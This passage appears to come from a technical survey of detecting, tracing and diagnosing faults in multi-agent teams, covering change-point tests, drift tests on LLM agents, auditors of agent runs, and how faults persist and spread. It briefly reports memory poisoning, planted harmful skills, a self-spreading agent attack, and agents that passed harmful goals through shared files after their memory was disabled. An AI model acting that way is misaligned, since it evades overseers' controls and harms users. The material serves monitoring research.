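No test can have both the shortest delay and the fewest false alarms, so theorists fix one and minimise the other. The statistician Gary Lorden considered all tests whose mean time to a false alarm is at least some chosen value. He then judged each test by its delay in the worst case:

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[(T-\nu+1)^+ \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{\nu-1}\right].$$

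This is the average delay for the onset time and earlier readings that make detection slowest. The +1 counts the reading at the onset itself. For the cumulative sum, the average delay is longest when the earlier readings leave $S$ at zero just before the onset, which is the case Siegmund's formula covers.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this kind are asymptotically optimal: their delay comes close to the best possible as the required time between false alarms grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the cumulative-sum test is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any false-alarm rate.

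Other criteria lead to other tests. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, sought to minimise the average delay when no false alarm had come first, $\mathbb{E}(T-\nu \mid T \ge \nu)$, and derived a rule that is nearly optimal in the worst case. *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, a survey by Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), covers four such formulations.

The optimality results assume that the readings are independent, that the change is sudden and lasting, and that the operator knows the distribution of scores before and after it. A deployed team rarely meets these conditions. With $k = 0.25$, the test is optimal for A's shift but not for B's.

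Dependence between scores increases false alarms the most. If neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.5, unusual stretches would last longer by chance, and false alarms at $h = 10$ would come every minute or two instead of every 35 minutes. Scores from a language-model team are likely to be correlated.

Small errors in the baseline matter too. An average over 100 healthy readings has a standard error of 0.1. If the operator's baseline is too low by that amount, every score looks 0.1 too high, and false alarms come every 9 minutes. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) develops tests for partly known baselines and ways to approximate the tests' false-alarm rates. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) instead fixes the acceptable delay for a given fault, then minimises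 false alarms over the possible baselines. This may suit an operator who knows how quickly a particular fault becomes dangerous but has little record of normal behaviour.

### Estimating the onset afterwards

After an alarm sounds, the operator can use the stored scores to estimate when the change happened. The usual estimate is the starting second that gives the largest total in the formula for $S_t$, which in practice is the second after the sum was last zero. In B's case above, the estimate is second 102, which is exactly when the fault began.

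For A the estimate is much less precise. Yao derived an approximate distribution for its error in 1987, and the standard deviation under that approximation is

$$\sqrt{26}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 5.1\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ readings},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For A, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this comes to about 20 seconds. For B it is a little over 1 second, though the approximation is meant for small shifts. The distribution also has long tails, so a 95 percent range for A's onset extends more than 40 seconds either way.

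Waiting for more data does not help pinpoint when the fault began. Only the ten readings between seconds 100 and 110 can help show whether A changed at second 100 or second 110, because both possibilities predict the same scores before and after. An hour of later readings would show beyond doubt that A is faulty but still leave the onset uncertain by 20 seconds.

Halving the noise in the score would cut the standard deviation to about 5 seconds, and taking ten independent readings a second would cut it to about 2 seconds.

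A changed 2 seconds before B, which is only a tenth of the uncertainty in A's estimated onset. If the operator estimated both onsets from the scores, A's would come first only about six times in ten. The operator can therefore tell from the scores that both robots changed, and roughly when, but not which changed first. The estimate is still useful for deciding which work to check, because rechecking everything A did from about 45 seconds before its estimated onset will usually cover the whole faulty period.

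### Many agents, and faults that spread

False alarms become more frequent as the team grows. With $h = 10$, three healthy robots together produce one about every 12 minutes, and a fleet of 67 would produce one every 31 seconds. To limit the whole fleet to one false alarm a day, the operator would have to raise $h$ to about 25.8, which would increase A's average delay to 100 seconds. The increase in delay is moderate because the required threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of robots.

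Testing each robot separately works best when a fault affects only a few of them. If all 67 robots shifted by 0.5 together, for example after a faulty software update, the operator would do better to watch the fleet's average. If the robots' random variations are independent, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.12, so the shift would move it by about four standard deviations and show up almost at once. But a fault in A alone would move the average by only 0.06 standard deviations, so the average is nearly useless for detecting it. An operator who doesn't know how many agents a fault will affect needs both tests.

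A fault that spreads lies between these cases, because it affects more agents as time passes. If the operator knows the possible paths and how long the fault takes to travel along them, one test can combine the evidence from all the agents. For each possible first agent and starting time, the test adds up each agent's evidence from the moment the fault would have reached that agent. It raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold. For the delivery robots, this test detects trouble about as fast as B's own alarm, since B provides most of the evidence.

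It is much weaker at finding where the fault began. Suppose the operator knows the size of both shifts and that a fault takes 2 seconds to pass between A and B in either direction. B's scores clearly show that its shift began at second 102. Either the fault began at A at second 100 and reached B at 102, or it began at B at 102 and reached A at 104. The two explanations differ only in whether A's scores were shifted during seconds 100 to 103. An operator who picks the likelier explanation from those four readings will be right 69 percent of the time.

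That figure would reach 95 percent only if the fault took about 22 seconds to travel between the robots. A faster detector wouldn't help, because the scores contain no evidence beyond the four readings. Determining the order requires another measurement, such as a check of A's position against a fixed marker. In teams trained by reinforcement learning, the critic can sometimes help correct a wrong first flag.

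### Detecting a change in an agent's answers

Language-model agents don't produce a score every second, and an operator may see only an agent's inputs and outputs. The operator can get comparable measurements by asking the agent the same questions on different dates. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) builds statistical tests around this idea. The method is called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS).

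The method asks every agent each question several times and converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. It averages the vectors for each question, which gives one table of numbers, $\bar{X}_n^{(t)}$, for agent $n$ on date $t$. The difference between any two agents, or between one agent on two dates, is

$$D = \left\|\bar{X}_n^{(t)} - \bar{X}_{n'}^{(t')}\right\|_F,$$

the square root of the sum of all squared differences between the two tables. The method then places every agent on every date as a point on a map with few dimensions, so that the distances between points match these differences as closely as possible.

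To test whether an agent has changed, Bridgeford and Helm measure how far its point has moved between two dates. They then shuffle the agent's answers between the dates many times and measure the distance after each shuffle. If the agent hasn't changed, the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. A second test, which takes far less computing, compares a whole group of agents at once by randomly swapping the two dates for each agent.

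Bridgeford and Helm tried the tests on 99 agents that imitated members of the U.S. Congress. All ran on the same small language model, and each drew on its politician's tweets up to a given date. The agents answered 300 questions, split equally among public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate, 25 times each, at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. If the method worked, the public-health answers should have changed most around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the answers about sweets should have shown no such pattern.

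The results mostly fit. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the changes between successive dates by size and compared that ranking with how close each change was to April 2021, the midpoint of the pandemic's first two years. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for public health (p = 0.014), 0.34 for general politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 for sweets (p = 0.956). Public health differs clearly from sweets but less clearly from general politics, because there are only 13 intervals and the two correlations are not far apart.

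The agents' answers changed somewhat on all three topics, so an operator would have learned little from a positive test without the control questions. Operators could likewise include questions on a subject that a suspected fault should not affect.

The test for single agents also raises false alarms. In simulations, it wrongly reported a change in 5 to 10 percent of cases, compared with an intended rate of 5 percent. With 99 unchanged agents, that would mean about 5 to 10 false reports at each comparison. A variant that sets aside some of the answers comes close to the intended rate but misses slightly more real changes. The group test stayed at about 5 percent in most settings.

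The method can only place the start of a change between two rounds of questions, which were about half a year apart in this study. Weekly questions would narrow that to a week. The method also shows only that the answers changed, not whether the cause was the model, the stored documents, a tool or the surroundings. In the Congress study the model stayed the same, so the tweets were the likely source, but a real operator may not be able to hold anything fixed. The simulated politicians also answered separately and never worked together on a task, so the study doesn't show how well the tests work when agents pass faults to one another.

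### Baselines that move because agents learn

A test between two dates is of limited use if agents are supposed to change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended TDKPS to follow a team continuously. They reduced the positions of all the agents to a single number for each round of the simulation. A control chart then raises an alarm when this number leaves the range

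$$\hat{\mu} \pm c\,\hat{\sigma},$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference period and $c$ sets how strict the chart is. With independent, normally distributed values and $c = 3$, a false alarm comes about once in 370 readings.

Their simulated team had five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, each with its own memory of questions and answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed from time to time, and an agent that did not receive the updates directly could learn them only by asking another agent. Agents that always kept their first answer ended up with about 20 percent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that updated their memories did much better, so in this team a lack of change would have been the fault.

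Helm and colleagues first used rounds 100 to 300 as a fixed reference period. As the agents kept learning, the team's number drifted out of the range calculated from those rounds and set off repeated false alarms. When the researchers calculated the range from the latest 200 rounds instead, it shifted as the team changed, and most of the false alarms disappeared.

But faults also become part of a moving baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that if a lasting shift changes only the mean of independent readings, the chart can detect it only until readings taken after the shift fill the reference window. After that, alarms are no more frequent than in a healthy team. A moving baseline can also miss a change that is slow compared with its window.

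The cumulative-sum test has the same weakness if its baseline moves. Suppose the operator subtracts each robot's average over the previous 200 seconds from its score. At second 200, half the readings in A's window are faulty, so the apparent shift has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 and no longer adds to the sum. By second 300, the shift has vanished. On average, A's readings raise the sum by about 12.5 before it starts to fall. This is enough to pass a threshold of 10, but the sum may never reach 17.4. Even if A sets off the alarm, the alarm later stops while the sensor is still faulty.

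One solution is to keep both baselines. If the latest scores look normal against last week's behaviour but not against the behaviour at launch, the team has changed since launch, and a person can check whether a software release or new information explains it. The operator still has to decide which changes are legitimate, because the scores don't show that.

The control chart is not yet ready for live use. Helm and colleagues calculated the team's positions from the whole run, including rounds after the one they were judging. A live monitor would have to fix the map in advance or keep realigning it. The chart also covers the team as a whole and doesn't identify the agent that changed. Separate charts for each agent could do that, but would produce more false alarms.

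### Auditing a run before it finishes

A run by a language-model team may last only a dozen steps, too few to build a statistical baseline, so a monitor has to judge the content of each step. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model as an auditor that does this during the run. After every step, the auditor reads everything so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm, naming the step where the run went wrong and the agent responsible.

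The auditor looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. This may not be the step where unusual behaviour began, because an agent can act strangely for some time without spoiling the result.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,272 labelled runs of mathematics, programming and general research tasks, of which 1,158 were safe and 1,114 had failed. More than half of the failures were artificial. The researchers inserted an error, such as a checking agent misreading a test result, into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. For runs that had failed naturally, GPT-5.4 proposed candidate errors in five separate attempts. The same model then assessed each candidate in three further checks and had to accept it in at least two.

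Training had two stages. The first used pairs of unfinished runs that differed by a single step, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. The auditor had to learn to continue in one case and raise an alarm in the other. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward that grew as the named step came closer to the labelled one:

$$r_{\text{step}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{k}-k^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

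where $\hat{k}$ is the auditor's step, $k^*$ the labelled step and $\sigma$ a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls off. Naming the right agent earned additional reward.

The test set contained 169 safe runs and 163 failed ones. The auditor raised a false alarm in 4 of the safe runs, or 2.4 percent. In the failed runs, it flagged the exact step in 97 cases, flagged a wrong step in 28, and raised no alarm in 38. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, found the exact step in 54 percent of failed runs, compared with 60 percent for the auditor, but raised false alarms in 43 percent of safe runs. On a combined score for finding the exact step, the auditor scored 66.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6.

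The difference in false alarms would matter most in deployment. If a team completed 1,000 runs a day and 5 percent of them failed, the auditor would raise about 38 true alarms and 23 false ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise about 410 false ones. These estimates assume that ordinary successful runs resemble the ones in the test, which is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs with tool errors or steps that strayed from the goal. Runs with these flaws might set off more false alarms.

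The auditor's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 27 points in mathematics and 30 in programming, where most failures were artificial, but only 7 on research tasks, where most were natural. Part of the advantage may therefore come from learning to recognise inserted errors. But the auditor also led on Who&When, a separate benchmark of failed runs from other agent teams, where it found the right step 58 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4.1. Who&When has no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms the auditor would raise on unfamiliar teams.

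When the auditor raised an alarm in a failed run, its estimate of the step where the fault began was off by an average of 0.59 steps from the labelled one. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the detection delay, which is the number of steps between the error and the alarm. The time per check also matters if the agents wait for the verdict. The auditor took about 1 second per step on a data-centre processor, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 26 seconds, which would add roughly five minutes to a run of average length. These figures do not measure whether stopping the run after an alarm leads to a better outcome.

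Even a careful reader may not be able to identify a single step as the onset. Of the 28 alarms that gave the wrong step, 21 were off by one. In one of these runs, the question was whether cypress and *Ajuga* are both genera, and the correct answer was no. The managing agent answered "Yes" at step 1 without looking anything up, repeated the answer at step 2 and then submitted it. The label puts the decisive error at step 2, while the auditor chose step 1, where the false claim first appeared. Step 1 is more useful to an operator deciding which messages to distrust.

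## How long a fault lasts and whether it ends by itself

Suppose a technician repairs robot A's position sensor at second 300. A's scores return to normal, and so do B's, because B no longer has to correct errors in A's path. But if A had also been marking doorways on a map that all three robots share, B and C would keep steering by the misplaced doorways after the repair. A's scores would still recover, so an operator who watched only A would wrongly think the fault was over.

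### Kinds of persistence

A transient anomaly ends by itself, like a robot's hard stop for a person in the corridor. A sustained one, like A's sensor drift, continues until something removes it. A recurring anomaly stops and comes back, as when a robot loses its position every time it passes the same steel door. A dormant one has a cause but no symptoms yet, such as a misplaced doorway in a corridor that no robot has visited. Scores alone may not separate these cases, because between episodes a recurring fault looks just like a transient one that has ended.

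The direct test of whether a fault needs its source to continue is to remove the source and keep watching the rest of the team. Researchers have begun to measure this for faults in agents' memories. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) defines a persistence rate, the share of bad entries still active after a quiet period, and a use rate, the share of retrieved bad entries that get into an agent's prompt. A filter can push the use rate close to zero while the bad entries stay in the store, which leaves the fault dormant.

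*MemoryDojo* (2026) counts the later sessions that retrieve planted false information and groups them by the source of that information. Suppose 100 sessions retrieve it: 50 from the original entries only, 30 from entries the agent derived from them only, and 20 from both. Deleting the originals would then remove the false information from 50 sessions and leave the other 50 affected.

### What keeps a fault alive

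Stored memory is the simplest reason a fault lasts. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation said 2012. The wrong entry is as relevant and as recent as the right one would be, so memory searches keep returning it.

Routine saving to memory can also turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) tested an agent that reads outside content in the background, and tracked misleading social posts as they moved from the agent's short-term memory to its long-term memory. With web search off, the posts affected 17.8 percent of answers in a fresh session when the instruction to save was weakest, and 75.6 percent when it was strongest.

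Agents also learn from records of their own work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a flawed run as an example, imitates it and stores the result, which can mislead it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a longer loop that they call error reproduction. An agent follows a mistaken rule, stores a record of what it did, and later extracts the same rule from that record. Deleting the rule doesn't end the loop, because the agent can extract it again from the record.

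One remedy is to keep the records but write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. In tests with three language models in three simulated environments, this beat a memory of stored rules in all nine combinations, by 5 to 19 percentage points of task success. The evidence that the gain comes from avoiding reproduced errors is weaker, since it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. Each agent also worked alone, so the tests did not cover multi-agent systems.

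An agent's memory sometimes recovers from false notes by itself. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent answered questions from a store of notes and wrote its answers back, with no way to delete anything. In 220 runs that began with 90 percent of the notes false, the store nearly always ended up either mostly clean or almost entirely false. Only 3.6 percent of runs ended in the range between, compared with 20.6 percent if the results had been evenly spread, so an average over the runs would describe almost none of them.

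Chen and colleagues found that a fixed number of verified notes helped more early in a run than late. A check that admitted only notes consistent with the rest made matters worse, because it favoured the false majority. These results come from single agents that retrieved notes at random. When the researchers instead ranked notes by similarity to the question, the share of runs that ended almost entirely false changed by 50 percentage points.

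When several agents share a memory store, there are more copies of a faulty entry to remove. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a deletion has to reach every copy that any agent derived from the original, and that research on shared memory rarely tests whether it does. A fault may also continue through another channel after one is closed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed harmful goals to later agents through shared files after researchers had disabled their memory.

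The copies can also be hard to recognise. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compared 200 pairs of simulated runs. Agents summarised hostile messages into notes that passed a toxicity classifier, but other agents that read the notes still became more hostile.

Agents can keep a fault going between them even without long-term memory. If B repeats A's false statement and A takes B's message as confirmation, correcting only one of them leaves the other to reintroduce the error. A fault can also persist if the operator trains the next version of the model on the agents' output. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier research in which models trained on their predecessors' output lost rare cases and variety, though keeping the original data alongside the new can prevent this. Clearing every memory and message won't remove an error learned this way, because it is in the model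 itself.

### A simple model of spread

The same equation that describes some infections gives a first estimate of whether a fault will die out. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) traces such models to 1927. Let $i$ be the share of agents affected, $b$ the rate at which an affected agent passes the fault on, and $c$ the rate at which affected agents become clean. Then

$$\frac{di}{dt} = b\,i(1-i) - c\,i.$$

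The first term is new cases, which need both an affected agent and an unaffected one, and the second is recoveries. The two balance when $i = 1 - c/b$, so with $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1$ per hour, the affected share settles at 75 percent. If the fault starts in 1 percent of agents, it reaches half of all agents in about 17 hours.

Doubling the cleaning rate to 0.2 lowers the settled share only to 50 percent. The fault dies out only if $c$ is at least $b$, and it does so slowly when the two are equal. A team with 75 percent of its agents affected would still have 9 percent affected a day later. Once the fault has spread, repairing the agent that failed first makes almost no difference, because it is one of many carriers. If agents didn't pass the fault to each other, $b$ would be zero and removing the source would be enough. At $c = 0.1$, the affected share would then halve every seven hours.

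Real teams break some of the model's assumptions. Many have only a few agents, so chance affects whether a fault lasts. At these rates, even in a large team, a fault that starts in one agent has about a one-in-four chance of dying out before it becomes established. A cleaned agent may also catch the fault again from its own memory, and the equation leaves this out.

The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to influence every other. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, replaced this with a map of who reads whose messages. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent *i* has adopted an error by round *t*, then

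$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $j$ runs over the agents that *i* reads, $\beta$ is the chance that one message passes the error on, and $\delta$ is the chance of recovery. A small error grows at first if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. Here $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the map, measures how strongly messages feed back through the team. For five agents it is 4 if everyone reads everyone, 2 if four workers talk only to a coordinator, and 0 in a one-way chain.

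To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The fitted recovery rate was between 0 and 0.025 per round. This rate may be too low for real errors, because the agents had no reason to correct a codeword and because the researchers counted all five as affected from then on once they had all repeated it.

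The growth condition predicts no growth in the one-way chain, where $\rho(A)$ is 0, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of agents. A fault can pass down a chain once and affect every agent without any feedback to amplify it.

Constant rates are another weak point of the simple model. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted the model to alarm spreading through a simulated crowd evacuating to a safe zone. No single pair of rates matched both the spread and the recovery. In separate runs, the two rates were hard to estimate, but their ratio was fairly stable. An operator might therefore predict the level at which a fault settles more accurately than how quickly it gets there.

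Projections from the model need the same caution. *AgentWorm* (2026) applied it to a self-spreading attack on 40,000 agents running the OpenClaw software, with each agent contacting five others per cycle. According to the formula, 36 to 58 percent of the agents would remain affected even if operators cleaned half of the affected agents in every cycle. The chance that one contact spreads the attack came from experiments, but nobody observed an outbreak of this size.

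### Errors that spread and errors that fade

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions, using six popular frameworks with three or four agents each. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth an average of 89 percent did, even though some of the teams had a reviewer whose job was to catch mistakes. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, but one planted in a worker reached only 16 percent of agents in one framework and 10 percent in the other.

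In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency. They ran 500 chains of two or three language models that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each model revising the previous one's text. Their score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third. Between one agent and the next, 35 percent of the claims they tracked were corrected, 21 percent remained errors and 7 percent got worse. However, factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

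Part of that improvement came from the choice of models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B third, so the final score also reflects Llama's accuracy. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33. This is worse than 0.27 but still better than the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it wrote first, so revision does seem to help.

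The difference between the two studies probably depends on whether later agents can check the claim. A language model's training covers a good deal about photosynthesis, but it can't show whether a company has moved its data. The way a claim is presented also matters. Xie and colleagues found that a bare false claim inserted into a message rarely reached the final result, but it usually did when they made it look like legitimate workplace guidance.

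Detection alone did little to end these faults. Xie and colleagues built a monitor that checks each claim and sends contradicted ones back for revision. In its strictest setting, it kept 94 percent of final results clean. With detection on but blocking and rollback off, 3 percent were clean, compared with 2 percent with no monitor. Later corrections also left more work to undo. Teams had produced one round of affected work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6.

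*EVOMAL* (2026) tested whether a fault outlasts its source. The researchers planted harmful skills in a shared library that coding agents copied from and added to. With the planted skills left in place, the affected share for agents running on the model Qwen3 rose from 35 to 67 percent over five rounds. When the researchers withdrew the planted skills at the start, the share still rose to 68 percent, because the agents had already written affected skills of their own. Results varied widely between models, and with some the fault faded. It persisted only if agents copied the harmful part and could find their copies later. Replacing the library's contents faster could even help the fault spread.

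### Waiting for an anomaly to persist

Waiting for several alarms in a row removes far fewer false alarms when successive scores are correlated, as they usually are, than when they are independent. For example, a healthy robot's score might exceed the threshold in 5 percent of seconds. If its scores are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. But if one false alarm raises the chance of another in the next second to 50 percent, the probability is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 percent, a hundred times higher.

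The delay is longest for weak faults. If scores are independent, a healthy robot's score would exceed the threshold of 1.645 three times in a row, causing a false alarm, about once every 2 hours and 20 minutes. B's score would do so about 8 seconds after its behaviour changed, but A's would take nine and a half minutes on average. A cumulative-sum test with the same false-alarm rate would take about 8 seconds for B and 48 seconds for A.

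Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole team, which they say has reached a "false consensus" only when the share of agents that hold an error stays above a threshold for several consecutive rounds. Shefin and colleagues instead measure how long a teammate's policy stays unstable in teams trained by reinforcement learning.

Operators also need a rule for closing alarms. Three normal readings in a row are not enough to declare a fault over, because A would produce them within about 4 seconds and B within about 32, with the sensor still broken. A better rule runs the cumulative sum in reverse, adding $k - x_t$ so that low scores count as evidence of recovery. With $k = 0.25$ and a threshold of 10, it would wrongly clear A about once every 35 minutes and take about 37 seconds to confirm a real repair. Clearing the alarm would show only that A's behaviour was normal again, and the shared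 map could still be wrong.

### Whether a diagnosis stays on the right cause

A diagnosis can be unstable even when the fault isn't. If the list of suspects changes every second, an operator may act on a name that is about to disappear from it. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, propose two measures of this for industrial sensors. Let the fault begin at $t_0$ and last $T_a$ steps, and let $t^*$ be the first step at which a true cause appears among the top $K$ suspects. Early identification is

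$$E = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{t^* - t_0}{T_a}\right),$$

and persistence, $A$, is the share of the fault's $T_a$ steps during which at least one true cause is on the list.

For example, suppose a fault lasts 20 seconds. The faulty sensor first enters the top three 5 seconds after the onset and is there for 8 seconds in total. Then $E = 1 - 5/20 = 0.75$ and $A = 8/20 = 0.40$. Mishra and colleagues combine the two in a score called TemporalHM:

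$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,E A}{\beta^2 E + A}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight, unrelated to the rate of spread above. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With $\beta = 1$ the score is the harmonic mean, 0.52 in the example. Mishra and colleagues write that a $\beta$ above 1 gives priority to speed, but their formula does the reverse. The example scores 0.44 with $\beta = 2$, closer to its persistence, and 0.64 with $\beta = 0.5$, closer to its early identification. Persistence can never exceed early identification, because a cause can't be on the list before it first appears.

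One paper's method replaces one sensor's readings with readings from similar normal periods and checks how far the anomaly score falls. In the paper's comparison, on data from a water-treatment test plant with 51 sensors and actuators, the method's two versions scored about 0.50 for the top three suspects. The best competing method scored 0.42, and KernelSHAP, a widely used general method, scored 0.06.

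These measures describe the diagnosis, not how long the fault lasts, so a five-second fault can have a persistence of 1. Calculating them requires the fault's true cause, onset and duration, which an operator knows only for test faults or after an investigation. The formulas are not specific to sensors, so a developer could plant a fault in a team of AI agents and use the measures to score how soon and how steadily a diagnostic tool identifies the faulty agent.

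## What makes something the root cause

A developer who plants a fault in a team knows where it began. After a natural failure, someone has to decide which of several events counts as the root cause. Operators often skip that decision and reason from the first alarm:

1. The agent flagged first deviated first.
2. The agent that deviated first caused the failure.
3. The cause of the failure is the place to intervene.

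Together, the three premises imply that the operator should intervene on the agent flagged first. Each is often true, but the conclusion depends on all three. If each held in 80 percent of failures, independently of the others, all three would hold in only 51 percent.

### From the first alarm to the place to intervene

The order of alarms can differ from the order of faults. Among the delivery robots, B's alarm sounds before A's, although A's sensor failed first. Relying on the order of alarms is safer when faults spread slowly. If A's drift took more than about 31 seconds to affect B, instead of 2, A's alarm would sound first on average. The first alarm is also easy to look up, so it is a reasonable place to start an investigation.

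The first agent to deviate may have nothing to do with the failure. Suppose robot C takes a detour around a cleaning cart, and a minute later robots A and B collide at the other end of the building. C deviated first, but the collision would have happened without its detour. In teams of language-model agents, a later step may also undo an early mistake. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns no responsibility for a deviation if the run later returns to a valid state.

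The best argument for blaming the first deviation is that effects cannot come before their causes. If agents deviate only because of their own faults or because a teammate has deviated, the first deviation must come from the agent's own fault. The operator still has to show how that fault led to the failure. The argument fails when something outside the team, such as a wet floor or a new version of the underlying model, disturbs several agents and the most sensitive one reacts first.

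Even a correctly identified cause may be the wrong place to intervene. Repairing A's sensor, for instance, does not correct the shared map. If an agent copied a false figure from someone else's website, the operator cannot correct the website but can stop the team from publishing the figure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not make the run succeed.

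A cause left in place can produce new failures by other routes. If a research agent supplies bad figures to five writing agents, blocking one writer still leaves the other four with those figures. A lasting repair therefore requires finding the cause, though an operator may first need to limit the damage elsewhere.

### One trace, three root causes

Researchers use at least three definitions of the root cause. The simplest is the first deviation, the earliest step at which any agent departs from its baseline or specification. An investigator can apply it without working out what would have happened without the deviation.

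Wang and colleagues instead use the earliest decisive error, following the authors of the Who&When benchmark. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tilde{\tau}^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. Every step whose correction gives $Z = 0$ is a decisive error, and the root cause is the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \underset{(i,t)\,:\,Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i,t)})=0}{\arg\min}\ t.$$

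Chen and colleagues look for the step at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. Chen and colleagues add a rule for cases where a later agent has the job of checking for a mistake. The run remains recoverable until that agent misses the mistake, and the checker is then responsible for the failure.

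Suppose a team has to report a company's revenue for 2025:

- **Step 1:** The researcher opens the 2024 annual report by mistake.
- **Step 2:** The researcher notices the year and opens the right report.
- **Step 3:** The researcher states revenue of $48 million, although the report gives $84 million.
- **Step 4:** The analyst calculates growth from the wrong figure.
- **Step 5:** The verifier approves the draft without opening the annual report.
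- **Step 6:** The editor shortens the text.
- **Step 7:** The writer publishes it.

| Definition | Root cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First deviation | Researcher, step 1 | The researcher opened the wrong report. |
| Earliest decisive error | Researcher, step 3 | Correcting the figure saves the run, while correcting step 1 does not. |
| Failure becomes inevitable | Verifier, step 5 | Nobody after the verifier has the job of checking the figure. |

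The verifier's approval is also a decisive error, because a proper check would have sent the draft back, but it isn't the earliest one. One careful labeller could therefore choose step 3 and another step 5 without either making a mistake. A diagnostic tool that answers "step 3" would be correct by only one labeller's answer.

Annotators who agree on the definition of a root cause can still disagree about where it is. Chen and colleagues' three expert annotators all looked for the step at which failure became inevitable. In their first round, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step.

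The rule about checkers can also distort statistics about which agents need work. Suppose the researcher states 100 wrong figures in a month and the verifier catches 90. Under the rule, the ten published errors all count against the verifier, and the researcher appears to have caused no failures. Under the decisive-error definition, all ten count against the researcher. If the operator removed the verifier, the team would publish all 100 errors, and both definitions would count them against the researcher.

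Taken literally, the inevitability formula has another problem. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so there may be a small chance that the writer notices the wrong figure at step 7. Failure would then not be inevitable until publication, because some continuation would succeed. The rule about roles avoids this result, but only if everyone knows which agent was supposed to check what.

It is often unclear which agent is responsible for a failure. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the task required places within a five-minute walk. The coordinating agent handled that requirement at step 14, the web-browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. The coordinator may have failed to pass the requirement on properly, or the browsing agent may have ignored it. For teams stuck in a loop, Wang and colleagues propose a clearer rule. The planner is responsible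 if it keeps giving the same command after repeated errors, and the agent carrying out the commands is responsible if the planner tries valid alternatives and still gets wrong results.

### When no single correction saves the run

Suppose a team has no verifier, and its client rejects any report that contains a wrong figure. The researcher gets the revenue wrong, and the analyst independently gets the number of employees wrong. Correcting either mistake leaves the other in the report, so the client would still reject it. Neither mistake is therefore a decisive error, and under that definition the failed run has no root cause. Under the inevitability definition, the root cause is whichever mistake came first, and the other agent's mistake is not identified.

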